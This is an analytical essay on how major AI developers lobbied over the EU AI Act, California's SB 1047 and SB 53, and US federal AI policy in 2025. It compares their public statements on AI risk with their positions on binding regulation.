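Parliament adopted its version of the Act on June 14, 2023, and began negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. By autumn the negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, reported that in November Germany, France and Italy turned against this system under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The best known of these were Mistral, a Paris start-up only months old, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Both built foundation models and hoped to compete with American companies.

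The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their support for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and their opposition to "un-tested norms". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that breaking a code would at first carry no sanctions, though the governments might add penalties later if they found violations. Despite the word "mandatory", the proposal was closer to a voluntary commitment than to a binding rule.

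Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), the joint paper also opposed Parliament's suggestion that a code of conduct should at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments thought customers would then trust smaller European developers less, and wanted the same code for everyone.

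It is hard to say how much of this came from the companies. A government that wants a national AI champion has its own reasons to spare it from regulation, and Wissing openly gave competitiveness as his. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that November that the Act should remain a product safety law for applications. His position was at least consistent, since he had not signed the statement warning of extinction from AI.

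The large American companies had made much the same argument about applications. The Future of Life Institute later compared companies' policy records and reported that Google and DeepMind lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against a high-risk label for general-purpose models and wanted the duties to fall further down the supply chain. Meta opposed strict obligations for these models and sought exemptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun called the EU's approach too restrictive. Microsoft, like Google, wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever chose to use a model for a high-risk purpose. The institute found no public information about Anthropic's position on the Act.

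That comparison is only a rough guide. The institute campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose models and relies largely on press reports. It also dates OpenAI's lobbying to 2023, although OpenAI sent its main paper in 2022.

The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. On November 28, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure". Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. They also note that the final text dropped "foundation models" as a separate category and referred only to general-purpose AI.

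Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tier for models with "high-impact" capabilities. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above that threshold.

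The AI Act does not require an authority to approve a model before release, so it is less strict than the licensing system Altman described to the Senate. But it is binding and carries fines, so it is much stronger than what France, Germany and Italy had proposed. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains them in detail.

### Does the charge of hypocrisy hold?

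Perrigo's article contrasted Altman's public calls for regulation with OpenAI's private lobbying. Part of that contrast is weaker than it looks. OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, so the paper can't have been a retreat from that request. Altman also repeated the objection to the high-risk label publicly, to reporters in London.

The two positions also concerned different systems. OpenAI wrote to Brussels about GPT-3 and an image generator that customers were already using. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked at the hearing what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which he said might take a long time to arrive. OpenAI made the same distinction in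 its post of May 22. It is consistent to believe that such a future system needs a license but a tool for drafting job advertisements doesn't.

OpenAI's conduct in this period looks much like that of a company with honest objections to a bill's design. It named specific clauses and proposed substitutes. After Parliament replaced the high-risk label with separate duties for foundation models, OpenAI said it supported the new category. Its position on fake content was also consistent. In 2022 it asked the EU to rely on disclosure rules, and in 2023 Altman told senators that people need to know when they are talking to an AI.

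Altman's exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham is harder to reconcile. When Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Graham cut him off before he could finish the next sentence, so Altman may have been about to mention a threshold. But anyone who heard only that exchange would think he wanted licenses for ChatGPT.

An interrupted answer does not fully explain the difference between Altman's statements on audits. When Blumenthal asked about independent testing and labels that would tell people how far they could trust AI systems, Altman said that independent audits of models already in use were "very important". In a post six days later, he and his colleagues listed audits among the burdens that should not apply to weaker models, and said that society's likely approaches to today's systems seemed appropriate.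 Perhaps he meant voluntary audits at the Senate hearing and compulsory ones in the post, but he did not say so.

OpenAI's 2022 white paper proposed no special rules for much more powerful models. If the company believed such rules would be needed, the AI Act was the most advanced bill in which to put them. The white paper came closest when it requested a quick way to add new high-risk uses as AI improved. It discussed GPT-3 throughout, although OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-4 by then. Altman testified that the company spent well over six months testing GPT-4 between training it and releasing it in March 2023.

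There are innocent reasons for this. Companies rarely tell regulators about unreleased products, and the officials had asked for comments on an existing draft. OpenAI may also have proposed licensing because months of testing GPT-4 had persuaded it that stronger rules were needed, though Altman told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's released tools "vastly outweigh the risks".

In London, Altman cited "technical limits" as a reason OpenAI might withdraw from the EU. In its white paper, OpenAI had told officials that the high-risk rules would cover too much and slow down safety fixes, but not that any requirement was technically impossible to meet. Altman's reported remarks do not name such a requirement either, which makes this the least supported of his objections.

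The two requests also had very different stakes for OpenAI. Congress had no licensing bill close to passage, and the license Altman proposed would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling, whereas the EU's draft could have brought new duties for its existing products. Someone who sincerely feared future models might have taken both positions, but so might someone who wanted to look responsible without accepting much regulation. Altman could have made his motive clearer by naming the threshold above which a model would need a license.

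Without a fixed threshold, the line between today's AI and dangerous AI can move upwards with each new model. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in late 2025, still argued that AI at "around today's capability levels" should face minimal additional regulation, and treated superintelligence separately. By then, OpenAI was selling models far stronger than GPT-4. If the threshold had always been superintelligence, OpenAI had not changed its position, but the licensing plan had also not yet applied to any product.

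The other companies' warnings can also be compared with their lobbying. Hassabis signed the extinction statement while Google was arguing that the Act's duties should fall on its customers, and Microsoft's signatories were in a similar position. Both companies could point to the difference between present and future systems, as OpenAI did. Microsoft had also asked for licensing. On May 25, 2023, its president, Brad Smith, presented a blueprint in Washington that called for a new government agency and licenses for highly capable models, so the apparent inconsistency was about as great as OpenAI's. Amodei signed too, but there is no public record of Anthropic's dealings with the EU to compare with his signature. Meta's position was consistent, since it opposed strict rules and its chief AI scientist rejected the warnings of catastrophe, but that has no bearing on whether it was right about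 the danger.

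## California's SB 1047 in 2024

Two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill with binding duties for companies that train the largest AI models. Unlike Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, it set a threshold for the models it covered. By late August 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all headquartered in California, had each given lawmakers written views on the bill.

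### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training both used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The computing threshold is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* reported that no model of the required size existed yet. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could adjust the computing thresholds.

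Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from an AI model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

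Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol covering its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

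SB 1047 combined a transparency rule, an audit and a duty of care, but it did not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Developers would be the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could dispute their judgement in court.

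Private citizens could not sue under the bill. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a training run that used $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $20 million and then $60 million. These fines were available only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation before harm occurred, and could sue for damages.

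### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the state Senate passed it on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The vote was 32 to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The most important changes came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 15. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom received it on September 9 and vetoed it on September 29.

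Early versions of the bill were stricter. The March text would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training, and it would have had a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, issue guidance on safety. Meta objected to the June text, Anthropic first wrote about the July text, and OpenAI's letter addressed the August text, so some of Meta's objections concerned clauses that legislators later changed.

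### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the appropriations committee a letter headed "support if amended". Anthropic wrote that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm "in the near future" and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk themselves, but that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form".

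Anthropic's main complaint was that the July text let the state sue a developer for large penalties over a safety plan that fell short of a standard, even if nobody had been hurt. The company argued that nobody yet knew what the standard should be. Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had taken its leaders months to write and still proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic also argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models might write the wrong practices into law.

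Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. The state would act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, lied about its plan or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack.

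This depends on companies believing that a catastrophe is possible. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen found this line "jaw-dropping". An attack would also harm members of the public, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer is able to pay. Still, hardly anyone in 2024 knew what a good plan looked like, and someone would have to know that before the state could punish a bad one.

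The bill that passed in August met some of Anthropic's requests:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly adopted: fines need harm or an imminent threat, but a court can order a developer to stop any violation |
| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the safety plan in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
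| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models received some of its powers |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | Not adopted |
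| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Not adopted |
| Delete a catch-all clause covering other harms of similar gravity | Not adopted |

Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sought a large penalty from a developer that released a covered model under a careless safety plan, even if nothing went wrong. In the same case, the final bill would have let the state ask a court to make the developer fix the plan, but not collect a fine unless the public was in imminent danger. Legislators went slightly further than Anthropic had asked. The company had accepted early enforcement against a developer that published no plan at all, but under the final bill that developer would normally face a court order and no fine. Cohen thought the change weakened the bill less than it seemed to,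 because lawyers would probably scare most companies into complying anyway.

Legislators also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a weaker duty of "reasonable care". Lovely judged that Anthropic had won most of what it wanted, but Anthropic described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

### Did Anthropic support the bill?

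Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He warned of a growing potential for serious misuse of AI, perhaps in as little as one to three years, and said a company like Anthropic could feasibly bear the burden of complying. He also listed the company's remaining concerns, including the power to seek court orders before harm occurs and the new rules for auditors.

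Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic supported SB 1047. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had announced its support, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* also counts it as an eventual supporter. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported that Anthropic had neither formally opposed nor endorsed the bill.

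Anthropic assessed the final bill favourably but did not endorse it, as LexisNexis reported. In July it had promised its support only if legislators made all of its proposed amendments, and said that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made some. Legislators made some of them. The heading of Anthropic's August letter named the bill but, unlike the July heading, stated no position. In the letter, Amodei offered "pros and cons", hoping to inform Newsom's decision, but did not ask him to sign or veto the bill. Anyone who calls Anthropic an opponent is thinking of its July position or of TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, so the group's opposition is weak evidence of any one company's position.

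Anthropic's complaint about audits was new, since the July letter had not mentioned them. A new complaint after a concession can be a sign of bargaining, but the August amendments had changed who would write the rules for auditors, and Anthropic did not make its favourable view depend on a further change. It still described the danger as grave, and in August gave a date for it, while its view of the bill improved as legislators amended it. An honest objector would behave in much the same way, as would a company that had bargained well and saw no reason to use political capital on an endorsement.

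### Whose authority, and which danger?

OpenAI's objection was mainly about California's authority. Its letter to Wiener, also dated August 21, had the word "oppose" in its heading. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safe development and accepted that chemical, biological and nuclear risks needed attention. But it argued that these were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. OpenAI also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

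In the letter, OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. One would give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for AI education. As described in the letter, none of the bills would have imposed safety requirements on OpenAI.

In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter about the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his statement that Meta shared the goal of "safe and responsible development". But Sherman objected that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and it did not want to be held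 responsible for what other people did with them.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google was objecting to the remedy, and other industries have often been wrong when they made this kind of forecast. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. One of its lobbyists told The Nation that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

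Investors were more hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable" but said the bill would fail to achieve it and would hold back investment. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) said it shared the goal but warned of "severe unintended consequences". A letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that criminal liability applied only to a company that lied about its safety testing. Legislators later removed the perjury clause that had caused the alarm.

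The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill from March. CalChamber (2024) said it shared Wiener's goal but that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. By August 23, the coalition was telling legislators in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. Individual members might have had useful objections to particular clauses, but the coalition's joint position gave legislators nothing to amend.

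Eight organisations did dispute the danger in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers wrote of the bill's mass-casualty scenarios, "These harms are theoretical." They said nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, and cited research that found "no existential threat to humanity" from language models like ChatGPT. The first point was true in 2024 but would count against any law meant to prevent a first disaster. The research concerned existing models, while the bill was written for larger ones. The signatories, listed in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but no frontier developer signed in its own name.

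Elon Musk, who runs the frontier developer xAI, supported SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes him and Anthropic as cautious supporters. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI might have been one motive, although xAI also planned to train models large enough for the bill to cover.

In the table, a dash means that published accounts of the letter or statement mention no position on the point.

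| Who, in 2024 | The danger | The remedy | California's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber coalition, March and August | Shares the goal | Disputes | Disputes |
| Meta, June | Shares the goal | Disputes | — |
| Anthropic, July | Accepts | Disputes | Accepts, except on military uses |
| Google, by August | — | Disputes | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Shares the goal | Disputes | — |
| OpenAI, August | Accepts | Says little about specific duties | Disputes |
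| Anthropic, August | Accepts | Mostly accepts | Accepts, because Congress may not act in time |
| NetChoice and seven others, August | Disputes | Disputes | — |
| Musk, August | — | Accepts, cautiously | — |

A company can say it "shares the goal" without committing to anything, and the phrase is weaker than Anthropic's statement that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm. But none of the frontier developers had told lawmakers that the danger was imaginary. Their letters are evidence that they disagreed about the remedy and about which level of government should act, but they are poor evidence that the companies had changed how seriously they took the risk.

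### The replies to OpenAI

Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day. According to the copy of his statement in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this as a sign that OpenAI found the bill's core duties reasonable, since it had already promised to test its models for the same dangers. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted it would.

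Wiener was nearly right about the provisions. OpenAI mentioned the safety plans, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to object that a state would be in charge of them. It never said that a test was impossible or that a deadline was too short. That doesn't mean OpenAI agreed with the provisions, since a company that thinks a legislature shouldn't regulate a field may see little point in correcting its drafts.

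His answer to the threat that companies would leave California was also mostly sound. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving the head office to Texas would not have exempted a company. A company could have avoided the bill by keeping a model off the California market, as OpenAI's letter had warned, but it would have lost a great many customers.

Some of the developers' own employees also disagreed with them. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for better protection for staff who warn the public about AI risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted their statement that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and legislators expanded the bill's whistleblower protections soon afterwards. In September a second group, including staff at OpenAI, Google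 and Meta, wrote a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reported on it, and California Compute's *SB 1047 veto* quotes the group's view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for severe harms. These employees had direct knowledge of how such tests worked. They also accepted some risk to their careers by signing, more than their employers took on by praising Wiener's goals.

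Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, told The Markup that the company should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures" when money and reputation were at stake. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. In August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, also wrote to Newsom and legislators, complaining that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that there was an actual bill.

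The complaint from OpenAI's former staff is fair unless the level of government was reason enough to oppose the bill. Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency, and SB 1047 was a state bill. His earlier argument that strict rules should wait for models much more powerful than existing ones did not justify OpenAI's opposition, because the bill's threshold was above the models then on sale. The bill was also milder than his plan, because it required tests and audits but no license. Its main addition was liability for harm, and OpenAI's letter did not object to that.

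### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill for reasons that few of the companies had given. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones were just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a similar argument in Brussels, where they wanted the law to regulate uses.

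Newsom sided with Wiener on the two broadest objections. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and the view that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Although he vetoed the bill, which OpenAI had opposed, he expressly rejected the company's argument.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text. The two complaints are compatible, since a law could cover small models in dangerous uses and exempt large ones in harmless uses. But such a law would probably have covered many more companies,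 and the start-ups that opposed SB 1047 would have had more to fear from it.

### How well the design objections hold up

The best argument that opponents objected to the bill's design concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw access, but Meta can do neither once it has published a model. If a stranger spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards and then used the model in an attack, Meta would still be the developer under the bill, and a court could ask whether it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' concern that companies would stop releasing such models, which many start-ups depend on because they can't afford to train their own.

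Organisations with less at stake than Meta shared its concern about open release. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported Wiener's goals but asked for changes to protect open-source developers. Wiener had already made some changes, and the final text did not require developers to shut down copies of a model that they didn't control. Developers could still be liable for modified copies, and removing that liability would have defeated much of the bill's purpose. Releasing a model should be risky for a company if the model can help to build a weapon, and developers of models without that ability have little to fear from a court. Meta was honest about the burden on open release, but its objection was persuasive only to someone who already thought catastrophe unlikely.

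The complaint that the bill's standards were vague was stronger in June than in August. "Reasonable care" is imprecise, but American courts have applied it to doctors, drivers and manufacturers for generations, and the bill listed what a judge should consider. Many developers had also made promises that were no more precise. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies, including Meta, had committed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Meta could argue without contradicting itself that a test good enough for a voluntary commitment was too crude for a lawsuit, but it was harder to argue that nobody knew how to begin. In a September coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, acknowledged the August amendments but dismissed them as changes "at the edges".

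OpenAI had a good argument that the federal government knows more about weapons than California does. The bill partly addressed this by requiring regulations under it to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and by giving way wherever federal law preempted it. The bill would not have prevented Congress from acting, and it would have mattered mainly if Congress did nothing. Anthropic expected Congress to do nothing, and OpenAI did not discuss that possibility in its letter.

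If OpenAI sincerely preferred federal rules, as its 2024 letter said, it should have asked Congress for binding ones after the veto. Instead, in May 2025 Altman warned senators against mandatory approval before release, which SB 1047 had never included. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, which fits the letter better. The two-year delay is hard to explain by principle alone, but new evidence about OpenAI's models or new state bills might explain it.

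In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a transparency bill without SB 1047's liability provisions or mandatory shutdown capability. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it that July (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Both had signed the letter that called the harms theoretical, so the design of SB 1047 was not their main objection. The California Chamber of Commerce softened its position to "opposed unless amended", which suggests that some of its objections in 2024 had been about the details of SB 1047.

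Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which let developers choose what went into their plans, as Anthropic had asked in July 2024. Its endorsement criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the July 2024 version of SB 1047, which Anthropic had refused to support, better than the August version, which it had judged probably worth having. In 2024 Anthropic had also told Newsom that transparency alone would leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval", and that a good law also needed liability or some other hard incentive. SB 53 had fines for breaking its transparency rules but no such liability for catastrophes. By Anthropic's own 2024 account, the bill lacked something essential, though accepting a weaker bill after a stronger one has failed is ordinary politics.

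## The United States in 2025: competition with China, preemption and lighter state laws

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to test powerful models for safety problems. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The White House then invited comments on a new national AI Action Plan. Binding federal rules for frontier developers had become less likely, but state legislators were introducing hundreds of AI bills.

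### What the companies told the White House

Comments were due on March 15. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described companies trying to influence a government that was moving from risk aversion to "full-throttle acceleration".

OpenAI's submission focused on the race with China. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He took the recent success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. He counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that they helped China, because states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

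Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", letting it test their models and learn about the risks. In return, participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

In 2024 OpenAI had argued that federal agencies should handle these dangers, but the federal scheme it now proposed was voluntary. The company still acknowledged the danger, with Lehane listing cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the risks that frontier models make worse.

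Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) came closer to playing down the danger. Google wrote that AI policymaking had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks" and welcomed the new administration's change of direction. It asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It also opposed making developers responsible for misuse by their customers, as it had in Brussels. But it wanted the government to be able to run voluntary tests of the most capable models for biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

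Meta devoted most of its submission to open models. According to Platformer, it called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned against export controls on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had given Meta and OpenAI a new argument for the policies they sought. Platformer points out that both had wanted these policies before DeepSeek was well known.

Anthropic (2025) also adopted the administration's vocabulary, opening with support for American "dominance" in AI. But it described the danger in more detail than the others. It expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help with parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence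 of them.

| Company, March 2025 | Main use of China | State laws | Federal role in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A reason for relief from state rules and copyright limits | Preempt those on frontier model security, for companies taking part | Voluntary partnership |
| Google | Part of a global competition that policy will decide | Preempt those on frontier models | Voluntary evaluations and standards |
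| Meta | A reason to leave open models free of export controls | — | — |
| Anthropic | A reason for tighter chip controls and government testing | — | Build testing capacity, then require tests if the evidence supports it |

A dash means that published accounts of the submission mention no position. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared all the submissions except Meta's and reported requests for preemption only from OpenAI and Google. Meta also favoured preemption that year, according to the Future of Life Institute.

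Platformer counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually uses it at least three times, but two of those uses are in the phrase "safety and security" and the other is in the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic presented AI risks as matters of national security. The loss of human control over AI didn't fit this framing. In its security proposals, Anthropic came closest to raising it when it asked for a study of how to keep "highly agentic models" under sufficient control.

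Anthropic's stated view of the danger had hardly changed since its letters on SB 1047. Its proposals on China also suited its business, because tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. After the White House published the finished plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of it but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers.

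### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, opened by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with the "command and control policies of Europe". When Cruz later asked about following the EU in requiring prior approval, Altman said that would be "disastrous".

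Lima-Strong summarised this as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release. That goes too far, because a developer can test a model without asking a government for permission. According to a machine transcript by Coconote, a note-taking service, Altman explained his answer by saying that a company needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models. He was describing how approval might reduce competitiveness, and did not say what harm it might prevent.

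Altman was also unenthusiastic about weaker measures. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." But he told Senator Brian Schatz that "some policy is good". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* then quotes him explaining that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he had learned more about how the world works.

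This may be sincere, but his example of overregulation was weak. He said OpenAI's new features often reached Europe late because the EU and some other countries "have this long process before a model can go out". The AI Act does not require official approval of general-purpose models, and its rules for them had not yet taken effect. Other European laws, or OpenAI's caution about them, must have caused any delays.

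Altman's forecast makes the reversal harder to explain. In 2023 he told senators that licensing was meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of the day. In his written testimony in 2025, he was "confident" that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, less than four years away, but he had stopped asking for licensing. He could reply that OpenAI's 2023 plan for international inspections was about superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, but he did not make that distinction to Cruz.

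Goldman noted that Altman did not refer to AI safety in his testimony, though the written version said that AGI's full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe".

### The moratorium and the executive order

Within days of the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The ban would have covered state and local laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", except those that helped companies build and deploy AI. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state and local rules it would have suspended.

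Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American companies in their race with China. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that some technology leaders had welcomed the idea when Cruz raised it in May, and that Altman had told him it would be difficult to comply with many different sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it.

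Anthropic publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a New York Times essay that June, Amodei called the ban too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast. He proposed a federal transparency standard that could eventually supersede state laws, so he was objecting to preemption without a replacement. In September, Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level". The Future of Life Institute saw this as a departure from the company's earlier stance, but Amodei had already proposed a federal standard in June, so it was at most a change of emphasis.

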